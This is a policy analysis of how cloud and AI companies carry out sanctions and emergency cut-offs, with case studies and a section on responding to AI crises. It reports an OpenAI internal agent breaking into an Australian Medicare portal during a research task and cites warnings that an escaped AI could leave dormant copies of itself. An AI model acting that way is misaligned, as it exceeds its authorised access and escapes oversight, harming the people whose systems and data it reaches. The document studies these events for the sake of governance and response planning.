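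A narrower order was possible for Mythos 5. Only a small group of organisations had access to it, and Anthropic knew who they were. Lutnick could have attached a list of approved users to the first letter, as he did two weeks later. Those users could then have kept a tool they were using to defend their systems. The list worked because it covered organisations and all their employees. Under the original order, even an approved American bank would have had to find out which of its programmers were foreign.

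Fable 5 was harder because anyone could sign up for it. The government could have limited the order to the countries in the military-intelligence regulation, but Anthropic already barred use from China, so this might have changed little. Restricting what the model did, instead of who used it, would have been more promising. Anthropic could have sent every programming request to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier, and left Fable 5 available for legal or financial work. This would have annoyed programmers, but far less than losing the model. But officials would have had to trust Anthropic to separate the requests correctly, just after Amazon had shown that Anthropic's existing safeguards could fail.

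An IEEPA order would more naturally start with a named foreign party. If OFAC had blocked the Chinese-linked group that officials reportedly suspected, everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. But Anthropic would have had to find that group among its users, and the distillation campaigns suggest that it might have taken a long time to do so and missed some accounts. The June order avoided this problem because switching the model off for everyone also cut off any false accounts.

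## How fast and how accurately have companies carried out other cut-offs?

Companies can often disconnect a customer within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but they usually take longer when an order allows it. They also tend to cut off people the order doesn't cover, either because they cannot tell whom it covers or because finding out would cost more than the customer's business is worth.

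| Case | Legal basis | Time from order to cut-off | Who lost access wrongly or unexpectedly | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe in Venezuela, 2019 | IEEPA | 63 days to the announcement, 84 to the planned shutdown | Nobody in the end, but Adobe planned to drop every Venezuelan customer | Adobe got a US licence by the day of the shutdown |
| WeChat and TikTok, 2020 | IEEPA | Due after 45 and 52 days, but never happened | Nobody | Judges halted the bans and Biden revoked the orders in June 2021 |
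| Tornado Cash, 2022 | IEEPA | Same day for GitHub and Circle | Developers and researchers who used the code lawfully | GitHub restored the code after 45 days, and OFAC removed the listing after two and a half years |
| TikTok, January 2025 | A 2024 law on foreign-controlled apps | 270 days, the whole notice period | Players of an American studio's game | Trump promised not to enforce the law |
| International Criminal Court prosecutor, 2025 | IEEPA | Up to 14 weeks (exact date not public) | The prosecutor also lost access to British bank accounts | The prosecutor moved to another email provider |
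| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025 | EU sanctions | Four days | Nayara disputed that the sanctions applied to its services in India | Microsoft restored service eight days later, after Nayara sued |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | ECRA | About 4 hours 40 minutes | Americans and permanent residents | The Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days |
| MiraclePlus, October 2026 | A 2022 intellectual property law | Up to 92 days to wind down | Not yet known | Still in force |

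How fast companies acted depended much more on when the order took effect and how clear it was than on technical difficulty. GitHub and Anthropic acted the same day because their orders took effect at once and it was fairly clear what they could switch off. TikTok's suppliers waited until the last night of a nine-month notice period. The order on Venezuela also took effect at once, but it did not mention software, and Adobe apparently needed two months to decide what the order meant.

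### Two bans that never started

On 6 August 2020, President Trump signed IEEPA orders against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and against WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app owned by Tencent. The orders gave companies 45 days before the bans took effect but left the Commerce Department to define which transactions were banned.

The department published its definitions on 18 September, two days before the WeChat ban was due, so companies had spent 43 of the 45 days without knowing exactly what they would have to do. App stores would have had to remove WeChat, and other companies would have been barred from hosting it, speeding up its traffic or processing payments made through it. The department gave TikTok another week in the app stores and put off the ban on hosting it until November.

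A group of WeChat users sued in August, arguing that many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app for keeping in touch with family and community. A federal judge in San Francisco halted the WeChat ban on the weekend it was due to start, finding serious questions about whether it violated the users' freedom of speech. The judge also mentioned narrower options, such as keeping the app off government devices. The TikTok bans failed mainly because of IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

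The long notice period gave the users time to find lawyers and get a ruling before anyone lost access. If the order had taken effect immediately, they would have had to persuade a judge to restore a service they had already lost.

### TikTok and the promise not to enforce

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that did not depend on IEEPA. It barred app stores from distributing TikTok, and other companies from hosting it, after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance had sold it. The maximum fine was $5,000 for each user. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so a supplier that ignored the law could in theory have been fined $850 billion.

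The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January. Biden officials said they would leave enforcement to Trump, who was due to take office on 20 January, but TikTok said this did not reassure its suppliers. On the evening of 18 January, TikTok shut down its American service, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

The cut-off also affected Marvel Snap, a card game made by the Californian studio Second Dinner. A ByteDance subsidiary published the game, so the law arguably covered it, but the studio had not expected the game to be cut off. A company that builds a product on somebody else's AI model could be surprised in the same way.

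The next morning, Trump, who was not yet president, promised on social media that companies would face no liability for keeping TikTok running. The service returned about 14 hours after it had gone offline. By relying on his promise, its hosting companies in effect risked enormous fines.

Apple and Google were more cautious. They restored the app on 13 February, nearly four weeks after removing it, once Attorney General Pam Bondi had written to them. In letters that became public in July 2025, Bondi told suppliers that they had not broken the law and that the Justice Department was giving up any claims against them.

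It is unclear how much protection such letters provide. A president can decide not to enforce a law but cannot repeal it, and the government generally has five years to seek a civil fine. A later administration might therefore seek one. The companies could argue that they relied on a written official assurance, which courts sometimes accept as a defence, but they would have to do so in a lawsuit over billions of dollars.

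If officials decide that an order under IEEPA went too far, OFAC can issue a licence that makes the prohibited conduct legal. This is better than promising not to enforce the law, because nobody has to trust a promise.

### Adobe's plan to drop a whole country

In August 2019, Trump used IEEPA to block the property of the Venezuelan government, including companies it controlled. The order did not block ordinary Venezuelans, and OFAC explained in published guidance that Americans could still deal with them.

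Adobe, which makes Photoshop and other design software, nevertheless announced on 7 October that it would close every account in Venezuela on 28 October. It first told customers that the order prevented it from giving refunds, then changed its mind. On 28 October, Adobe said the US government had given it a licence and that customers could keep their accounts.

Adobe may have found it hard to tell which customers were connected to the government. A freelance designer might work for a ministry one month and a bakery the next, and a company with a private-sounding name might belong to the state. But many customers were students, photographers or small businesses with no likely connection to the government. Adobe could have asked OFAC about the doubtful cases before telling everyone else to download their files.

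### One blocked employee at an unblocked court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. On 6 February 2025, Trump signed an IEEPA order against people involved in the court's investigations of Americans and their allies. The order blocked the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, but not the court itself.

In *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, published in May, Quell (2025) cited court staff who said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, and could not use bank accounts in Britain. Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and that it had never suspended its services to the court. It did not say in that reply who had disconnected Khan.

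Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, gave British MPs a clearer answer in February 2026. He said the court, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off, because customers can switch their own users on and off, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). One MP objected that Khan would have had no reason to give up the account voluntarily. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct Milward's evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

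Whoever closed the account, one blocked person lost email while colleagues kept theirs. This was possible because the customer could identify the person and each employee had a separate account. A cloud provider might cut off a blocked AI researcher at an unblocked university in the same way, but it would have to rely on the university to close the right accounts and not give the researcher another.

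The United States gave people more time when it sanctioned further court officials that August. *Treasury Allows Quick Wrap-Up of ICC Sanctions Deals* (2025) describes a general licence that allowed one month to wind down dealings with five people, as long as any payments to them went into frozen American accounts. One of the five, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, says he lost accounts with Amazon and Airbnb and that Expedia cancelled his hotel booking in France.

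### When another country's sanctions apply

On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns about 49 percent. Four days later, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, whose staff lost access to their email and Teams accounts. Neither the United States nor India had sanctioned Nayara.

Nayara argued that it had paid for its licences and that no Indian or American law required the suspension. It sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services within two days, before the court ruled. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and business done there. Microsoft serves many foreign customers through Ireland, which might explain why it suspended Nayara's services.

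Microsoft had become much faster since the period covered by its 2023 OFAC settlement, when it failed for years to notice blocked Russian customers. The comparison is rough, because the EU had named Nayara and the earlier customers had often bought through resellers. But it fits the idea that a fine makes a company quicker to disconnect customers. Nayara had the money to go to court within a week, but most wrongly excluded customers don't.

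### Why dropping an innocent customer can pay

Over-compliance, or refusing more than an order forbids, can be a sensible business decision. A company that cares only about money should drop a customer when the following is true:

**chance that the order covers the customer × expected fine > profit from serving the customer**

If a customer brings in $240 of profit a year, the company is better off dropping them when the chance that keeping them leads to a fine that year is higher than $240 divided by the fine.

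| Expected fine | Where the figure comes from | Drop the customer above |
|---|---|---|
| $377,700 | The fixed maximum for one IEEPA violation | 0.06 percent |
| About $2,200 | The average Microsoft paid OFAC per apparent violation | 11 percent |
| $1,000 | OFAC's schedule amount for a small transaction | 24 percent |

A company that fears the maximum penalty would drop a customer with a one-in-1,000 chance of being forbidden, while a company that expects a $1,000 fine would keep that customer. If the first company had 100,000 customers with that level of risk, it would lose 99,900 innocent customers to remove 100 forbidden ones.

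The "expected fine" should allow for the chance that OFAC never discovers the breach. If OFAC discovered only one breach in ten, the first threshold would rise to about 0.6 percent. But each monthly invoice could count as a separate violation, which would lower the threshold. Legal bills, bad publicity and the risk of prosecution lower it further.

This rule is hardest on small customers. Suppose one customer pays one invoice of $1,200, another pays one of $1.2 million, and the company makes a 20 percent profit on each. The maximum fine is $377,700 for the small invoice and $2.4 million, twice the transaction, for the large one. The company should drop the small customer if the chance of a fine is above 0.06 percent, but keep the large one until that chance reaches 10 percent.

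The company could also check who the customer is, but if that takes an employee half a day, it might cost more than the year's profit from that customer. Dropping the customer without checking would then be cheaper. This is probably why a large laboratory would get a phone call from its provider, while a student with a similar name might just get an automated email.

Companies sometimes wrongly close cheap accounts. In December 2018, Slack, a workplace messaging service, closed the accounts of people who seemed to have connected from Iran and other sanctioned places. Some of them lived in the United States or Canada and said they had only visited Iran. Slack apologised and restored accounts it had closed by mistake.

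Personal incentives probably make employees even more likely to refuse innocent customers, because they may have to explain to OFAC why they approved a blocked customer but will seldom hear again about an innocent one they refused.

### IEEPA's protection for honest mistakes

IEEPA also makes it safer to refuse people. One of the two protections in 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(3) covers debts. If a bank owes money to Norvane, the fictional blocked laboratory, and pays it into a frozen account as the rules require, Norvane cannot later demand that the bank pay again.

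The other, broader part bars courts from holding a person liable for anything "done or omitted in good faith" in carrying out IEEPA or relying on an order made under it. It appears to cover even a company that honestly misread the order.

Suppose a cloud provider closes the account of Norvane Dental, a small company that has nothing to do with the laboratory. The company has little to challenge in a lawsuit against OFAC, because OFAC made no decision about it. If it sues the provider, the provider can argue that it acted in good faith. The standard contract probably lets the provider suspend accounts and limits any compensation. Norvane Dental's best hope may be to send the provider its company records and wait for a reply.

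The protection would not cover a provider that used the order as an excuse to get rid of a competitor, because that provider would not have acted in good faith. A customer might also persuade a court that the provider was not really relying on the order, for instance if OFAC had already said in writing that such customers were allowed. The protection covers only action under IEEPA, so it would not have helped Anthropic with a claim over the June order, which came under ECRA. A court in Delhi also has no duty to apply the protection.

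Without the protection, companies would have a reason to check before refusing a customer. But they would face lawsuits from blocked customers with expensive lawyers, and might wait for a court's opinion before acting. Congress could instead protect the first suspension but require the company to review it within, say, three days if the customer objects. This would keep most of the speed while giving Norvane Dental a way to regain access.

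### Is broad refusal the price of speed?

Supporters of refusing service quickly and broadly can argue that a company can restore an account a week later, but nobody can undo a cyberattack or recover a model that has been copied. If a forbidden customer is hiding among thousands of accounts, switching them all off may also be the only way to cut that customer off on the first day.

A cut-off can still do severe damage. Legion LegalTech said the June order threatened its existence, and a hospital or power company could suffer serious harm within hours.

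The need for speed seems to justify suspending everyone in the first few hours of a real emergency, but much less so after that. It does not justify Adobe's plan, because the company had already taken two months and could have used that time to distinguish between its customers. A company that suspends everyone on Friday night should be restoring the easy cases by Saturday, starting with customers whose identity it already knows.

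### Licences and written answers

General licences can prevent some of these mistakes. The October 2026 sanctions on MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, are a recent example. MiraclePlus had given seed money for a stake in Shanghai Zhisuan, a company founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. A jury had convicted Ding of stealing Google's AI trade secrets.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026), a licence gave people until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, three related entities and certain companies majority-owned by these entities. The licence did not cover Shanghai Zhisuan, so Americans had to stop dealing with it at once. OFAC issued the licence on the day it announced the sanctions, whereas Adobe's customers had waited 12 weeks for theirs.

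An AI order could copy this arrangement by cutting off the dangerous laboratory immediately and giving its investors' other businesses more time. But the licence may not prevent every mistake. MiraclePlus has backed many start-ups, and the 50 percent rule does not block those in which it has only a small stake. A cautious cloud provider might drop them anyway, since it would lose little money by dropping a young company with little revenue. OFAC could discourage this by publishing a short answer saying that such companies are not blocked.

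Licence extensions can also become too predictable. After sanctioning the Russian oil company Lukoil in October 2025, OFAC at first let companies continue or wind down certain dealings with Lukoil's foreign arm until 13 December. A later licence moved the deadline to 17 January 2026 and relaxed a condition that payments go into frozen accounts. Extensions like this are useful when a business needs more time, but a company that expects one may put off replacing a supplier.

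Bondi's letters suggest that a large company may want an answer addressed to it, even when the public statement is clear. Before an emergency, OFAC could name an official whom each major provider can call and who can confirm a decision in writing within an hour or two. A provider that knew it would get an answer the same night would have less reason to drop every customer it was unsure about.

### Laws that forbid obeying US sanctions

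Other governments can make over-compliance illegal. The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) explains that the statute prohibits people and companies in the EU from complying with the foreign sanctions listed in its annex. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group that wants the EU to use the statute to protect the ICC, acknowledges that member states have applied it rarely and inconsistently.

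Telekom Deutschland, a company much like a cloud provider, cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of an Iranian state bank's Hamburg branch 11 days after the United States blocked the bank. The EU's highest court ruled in the case in 2021 that a company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if there is evidence that the company was obeying a listed American sanction, it must prove that it had another motive. Judges must also consider how much the company would lose by keeping the customer. Telekom Deutschland could lose a great deal, because its parent earned about half its revenue in the United States.

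American penalties can also be much larger. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 for breaching the statute, while BNP Paribas had to pay the United States nearly $9 billion. A European bank worried about penalties from both governments will therefore usually have more reason to fear the American ones.

The EU is now deciding whether to use the statute again. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole ICC, cutting it off from American technology companies, financial services and the dollar, and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that the Dutch foreign minister had called the statute the "nuclear option".

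People who work with the court want a quick decision. *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act* (Faggionato, 2026) quotes the court's registrar complaining that a "lack of clarity" from Brussels was leaving companies and charities uncertain. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that banks, insurers and technology companies risk American retaliation for serving the court, and argues that the EU should not treat the wind-down period as a reason to wait. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reports that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, prefers to look for alternatives first and called the statute a last resort.

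The Commission had still not decided by 4 December, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*, which also reports that one of the American licences expires on 7 April 2027. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) argues that the Commission should act before then. When the Commission last extended the statute, in 2018, the change took effect two months after its decision. On that timetable, it would have to decide by early February.

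The same delay would limit the statute's effect on a sudden AI order. A European cloud company that received an American request to disconnect a laboratory could comply for weeks before the EU made compliance illegal, unless the order came under a law already in the annex. The statute might matter more if the order lasted for months.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is broader. It forbids organisations to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. An American cloud provider with offices or customers in China could therefore be sued there for obeying OFAC. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" after the MiraclePlus sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

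### Moving away from American cloud providers

Some customers would prefer not to depend on American companies at all. After the reports about Khan's email, European critics said they urgently needed alternatives to American technology, according to heise online's *Criminal Court*. The ICC reportedly decided in October 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. In September 2026, Anderson's *US sanctions* was still discussing how the court could end its reliance on American technology.

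Replacing email and word processors is easier than running large AI models, which takes thousands of advanced chips. A European company would probably buy those chips from Nvidia, so American export controls could still affect it. But once the chips are in its own building, an American provider can't switch them off.

American providers are trying to keep these customers by making their services harder to cut off. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft offers a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time, and that it has set up a new governance structure in the EU. These changes should reassure a government that fears losing access, but they could also slow the enforcement of a legitimate emergency order, because Microsoft might not be able to shut down a disconnected machine remotely.

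Milward also said Microsoft was willing to defend its government customers in American courts, but filing a lawsuit does not suspend an IEEPA order. Unless a judge quickly paused the order, Microsoft would have to disconnect the customer while it argued the case or risk a fine for every day it waited.

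## Could intermediaries act quickly enough in an AI crisis?

Cloud providers and AI companies could probably shut off a known model or account within about a day of being alerted. They could need weeks to find a user who is hiding, and they cannot shut off copies of a model on other people's machines. The alert may also come late. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the government did not find out until September.

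### How long each step takes

A response involves six steps. Someone has to detect the problem. Officials then have to decide what to do and notify the right companies. Those companies have to identify the users, cut them off and confirm that they have done so.

The Australian case shows how slow detection can be. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked its public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that this review followed a July incident at Hugging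 Face. Without that incident, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice the breach.

OpenAI then waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It later explained that it had wanted to finish investigating first. Its email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

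| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| Total | 92 days |

OpenAI apologised for the agent's access and for its own handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. A more destructive attack would have been easier to notice, because hospital staff would quickly report that their computers had stopped working. The case is therefore better evidence about quiet intrusions than about obvious ones.

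Detection can also be quick when someone is looking for a problem. Amazon warned officials about Fable 5 two days after Anthropic released it, because Amazon's researchers had been testing the model's safeguards.

Officials then took about a day to decide what to do. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's account of a "whirlwind 24 hours" of tense calls between the company and officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. An IEEPA order could take longer if the president first had to declare an emergency.

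The table compares some of the fastest and slowest examples of each step. Some of the slow decisions were made outside emergencies, so they show what can go wrong more than what is likely in a crisis.

| Step | Fast example | Slow example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 days, for Amazon and Fable 5 | Up to 54 days, for OpenAI and the Medicare portal |
| Decide | About a day, for the June 2026 letter | 18 months, from officials' request for Nvidia's records on Megaspeed to the Entity List |
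| Notify | Minutes, for a letter to one chief executive | 9 days, for OpenAI's warning to reach the Australian prime minister's office |
| Identify the users | No time, if the company cuts everyone off | Years, for Microsoft's blocked Russian customers |
| Cut off | Under 5 hours, for Anthropic | 12 weeks, for Adobe's planned shutdown in Venezuela |
| Confirm | The same night, for Amazon's public notice | 10 business days, OFAC's deadline for reporting blocked property |

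In June, about three and a half days passed between the release of Fable 5 and its shutdown. The cut-off itself took less than five hours of that time, so faster engineering would have made little difference. Officials could save much more time by learning of a problem sooner or by agreeing beforehand on what would justify an order.

The last step is hard because a company can easily confirm that it closed the 12 accounts on a list, but it cannot prove that the same customer has no other accounts.

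### A dangerous model on one American company's servers

This is the easiest of the three crises to handle. The developer can shut down the model and ask the cloud companies that resell it to do the same. Judging by what happened in June, the decision would take about a day and the shutdown another five hours. If officials have already drafted the order and reached someone senior at each company, two or three hours in total seems achievable.

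If a developer refused to shut down a dangerous model, officials could turn to the cloud provider that rents it computers. But the provider might not know which machines held the model, and might have to switch off everything the developer rented, including models that hospitals and banks were using safely. If the developer owned its data centres, there would be no cloud provider to turn to, and officials would probably have to go to court to force the developer to comply.

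The legal basis is also weakest here, although the practical task is easiest. IEEPA requires a foreign threat and a foreign property interest, which an American company's own malfunctioning model may not involve, and it is unsettled whether ECRA covers remote use.

After the shutdown, the developer's older models would still be running, as Anthropic's were, and so would any copy of the model already stolen. Any malicious software the model had planted on other computers could also keep working.

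### A foreign group with false names at several clouds

Suppose a foreign hacking group has 40 accounts at four American cloud companies. One company traces an attack to three of the accounts and switches off their machines within minutes, but the other 37 accounts keep running.

OFAC could add the group to the SDN List under the existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks, but the list would contain the group's real name, which none of the accounts use. Details of the three known accounts, such as their payment cards, login addresses and patterns of use, would help the four companies more. A bank could also help, because it might see one card paying all four companies.

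With that information, the companies might find some of the remaining accounts within hours, but finding most of them could take days or weeks. The group could open new accounts in the meantime, as the distillers did.

The four companies also could not do what Anthropic did in June and cut everyone off. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google switched off all their customers, they would stop the hackers but also shut down much of the economy. They could perhaps suspend only new accounts with no verified owner, but a group that had prepared months earlier would escape the suspension.

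The group would keep the files it had already copied, the machines it rented from foreign companies, and any undiscovered accounts. An AI system that obtained computing power for itself would pose a similar problem. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that such a system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices.

### Copied weights and foreign servers

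A hub can remove a dangerous model's page the same day, and a cloud provider can shut off any customer it knows is running the model. Neither can do anything about copies that people have already downloaded to private machines.

If the model instead runs on a Chinese company's servers, American intermediaries have even less control. They can stop the company's dollar payments and refuse to sell it chips, but its existing machines will keep working. An allied government that agreed about the danger might switch off a data centre in its own territory within a day or two, but a government that disagreed might never do so.

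Officials may achieve more in this case by protecting the likely victims. If they know that a model can exploit a particular flaw in hospital software, they can warn hospitals that night and ask the software's maker to fix the flaw. The fix would protect the hospitals that installed it no matter how many copies of the model existed.

### Would identity checks save time?

Researchers proposed using cloud providers to regulate AI before the 2026 incidents. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should require providers to check the identities of customers developing advanced AI. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and, in some cases, enforce the rules by restricting access.

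Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably use billing information and basic technical data to tell training from the running of a finished model, and to measure how much computing each used. A provider could not check the training data or a safety test without seeing the customer's data and code. Heim and colleagues also expected customers to move to countries with weaker rules unless several governments adopted the scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) went further and proposed making providers refuse large amounts of computing to anyone they had not verified.

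In a crisis, identity checks would mainly help companies find the group's accounts and keep it from opening more. Suppose the group uses one account at a time. The share of the time it stays connected is then:

**time to find an account ÷ (time to find it + time to replace it)**

| Time to find a false account | Time to replace it | Share of the time connected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 6 hours | 89 percent |
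| 6 hours | 6 hours | 50 percent |
| 2 days | 1 week | 22 percent |
| 6 hours | 1 week | 3 percent |

These times are invented, but they show why banning accounts achieves little if the group can quickly open others. An identity check that made the group take a week instead of six hours to replace an account would help more than software that found each account eight times faster.

The group could prepare for this by opening spare accounts. Ten spares that each lasted two days would keep it connected for 20 days, however long it took to replace an account. Identity checks could still help by making spares expensive to obtain, but only if the government had required them well before the crisis.

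Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, also doubts that rules about training are enough, because developers can get more out of a finished model by giving it more computing power while it runs or by connecting it to tools. A provider that checks only customers with long training runs would miss these gains. But checking everyone who runs a model is harder, because API providers receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software.

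Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and found that 15 already had a working commercial basis. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second reviewer gave the same rating to five of the seven they checked. Cloud companies therefore seem to have many of the tools they need to deal with ordinary customers, but those tools are unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service.

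### An IEEPA order against named laboratories

The order proposed in the Just Security article would ban American cloud providers from supplying three Chinese laboratories with computing power for training. It would also let OFAC block the executives and engineers involved in distillation, and later any foreign cloud companies that help the laboratories.

Such an order would speed up decisions. Once the president had declared the emergency and OFAC had written the rules, officials could add another laboratory without repeating those steps. Cloud providers would also have had time to find and close the laboratories' known accounts.

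The order would do less to identify hidden customers. According to the article, the risk intelligence company Kharon found that listed Chinese technology companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Full blocking would automatically cover majority-owned subsidiaries under the 50 percent rule, but the proposed ban on training computing stops short of that. Officials would have to write an ownership test into the ban, and providers would still have to find out who owned each new customer.

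The wording might also let a laboratory that is barred from renting American machines for training rent them to run a finished model in an attack. Heim and colleagues' work suggests that providers could often tell the two uses apart. Officials could ban both, but that would affect more of the ordinary services that use the laboratories' models.

China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as the article acknowledges. If officials had not decided beforehand how much retaliation they would accept, they could spend the first day of a crisis arguing about it. The article's proposed export restrictions would exempt AI safety talks. An IEEPA order would need a similar exemption, since American and Chinese engineers might have to talk to each other to stop a dangerous system.

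### Contacts, drills and reporting deadlines

A 24-hour contact would be cheap and would have helped in Australia. If OpenAI had phoned a duty officer who could reach the prime minister's office, the warning might have arrived in an hour instead of nine days, although that would have saved less than a tenth of the 92 days.

A reporting deadline would have saved more time. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give large AI companies 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Fifteen days is still a very long time when an attack is in progress.

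Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered that breach. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to systems that a company offers to others, whereas the breach involved an internal agent. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes this gap. A developer could argue that any internal run was a test, even if the agent had reached real computers outside the company.

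*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular tabletop exercises in which AI companies, compute providers and government agencies rehearse an emergency. A more demanding drill could time the steps of a response, such as finding linked accounts across cloud companies, for which nobody has a reliable figure today. Officials could open ten test accounts at four cloud companies under different names, give one company the details of a single account at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and record how long the companies took to find the other nine.

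Some incidents may happen too fast for a duty officer to respond. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock trading after a sharp fall, for accidents such as AI agents interacting in ways that people cannot follow. These would act without waiting for a human decision, but a false alarm could shut down a working service, so the company would need a quick way to restart it. Against an adversary that adapts, Gruetzemacher instead recommends progressively stronger measures that people authorise.

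### Licences and legal protection

OFAC could write general licences before a crisis and publish the relevant one with the order. This would protect users and might also speed up the decision. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable.

Moving essential users to an alternative would be better than licensing them to keep using a dangerous model, which would defeat the purpose of the order. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider whether companies must be able to switch users to a backup or an earlier version. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, told Bracy's publication after the June order that companies that use AI should plan for models becoming unavailable. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when it disappeared.

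New legal protection would help mainly before the government issues an order. IEEPA already protects companies that follow an order in good faith, but a provider that suspends a customer after a phone call from an official has to rely on its contract with that customer. Congress could protect providers that suspend a customer for up to 24 hours at a named official's written request.

Protection from customer lawsuits would probably not have changed much in June. Anthropic could have acted a little over four hours sooner by obeying the phone call instead of waiting for the letter, but it kept the models running because it disagreed about the danger, not because it feared customers would sue. Protection would be more useful to a cloud provider that suspected an account belonged to hackers but could not yet prove it.

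Officials could also be encouraged to avoid formal orders if a company can suspend anyone at little legal risk after an informal request. The customer may then never learn who asked for the suspension. A written record, a short time limit and notice to the customer would reduce this risk.

### Limits built into chips

Chips could help enforce restrictions in foreign data centres, where intermediaries are weakest. A chip could be designed to slow down unless its signed digital permission is regularly renewed. American officials could then slow a dangerous customer's chips by refusing to renew the permission, without needing the data centre's help.

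If chips needed regular permission to keep running, the delay in cutting off a customer would depend on how often that permission had to be renewed. With a 30-day permission, a customer would keep its computing for an average of 15 days after officials decided to cut it off. A daily permission would reduce the average to 12 hours, but a failure at the permission server could then stop every chip that depended on it. The server would also be a valuable target for hackers. In 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches into its chips, partly because of the risk of hacking.

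Chips already in use would not have hardware controls, and owners could keep using those chips for years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion to Ansari's paper, found that existing policies assume hardware controls are feasible without showing that they are. The controls would also not stop people running compressed models on ordinary computers. They may be worth developing for large data centres, but officials could not rely on them if a crisis came soon.

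### Arguments over an emergency off switch

Intermediaries might be able to act quickly because so few companies are involved. According to Just Security, a Federal Reserve analysis in October 2025 found that the United States controlled about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, compared with China's 14 percent. A handful of American companies rent out much of the computing available to other developers, so officials could keep a phone number for each. Anthropic's shutdown took less than five hours, even though nobody seems to have rehearsed it.

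Supporters can add that an imperfect off switch can still be useful. Someone who has to change providers every few days will struggle to complete a long training run or coordinate a large attack. Even a short interruption could give a power company time to repair the flaw that the attackers were exploiting.

The 74 percent figure is less reassuring for small attacks. A laboratory that needs 10,000 chips for three months has few places to get them, but a hacker who needs 20 chips for a weekend can choose from many providers around the world. Controlling most of the world's computing therefore helps much more against large training runs than against individual uses of a finished model.

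There are strong objections to an order that restricts access to a model by nationality, like the one in June. The think tank R Street argues that export controls work on physical goods because officials can track serial numbers and visit sites, but that officials have no similar way to check who is using a cloud model. Users can hide their location, and an American can forward a model's replies to a foreigner. A complete shutdown avoids these problems because it stops new replies for everyone. Foreign providers and copied weights remain a problem for either kind of order.

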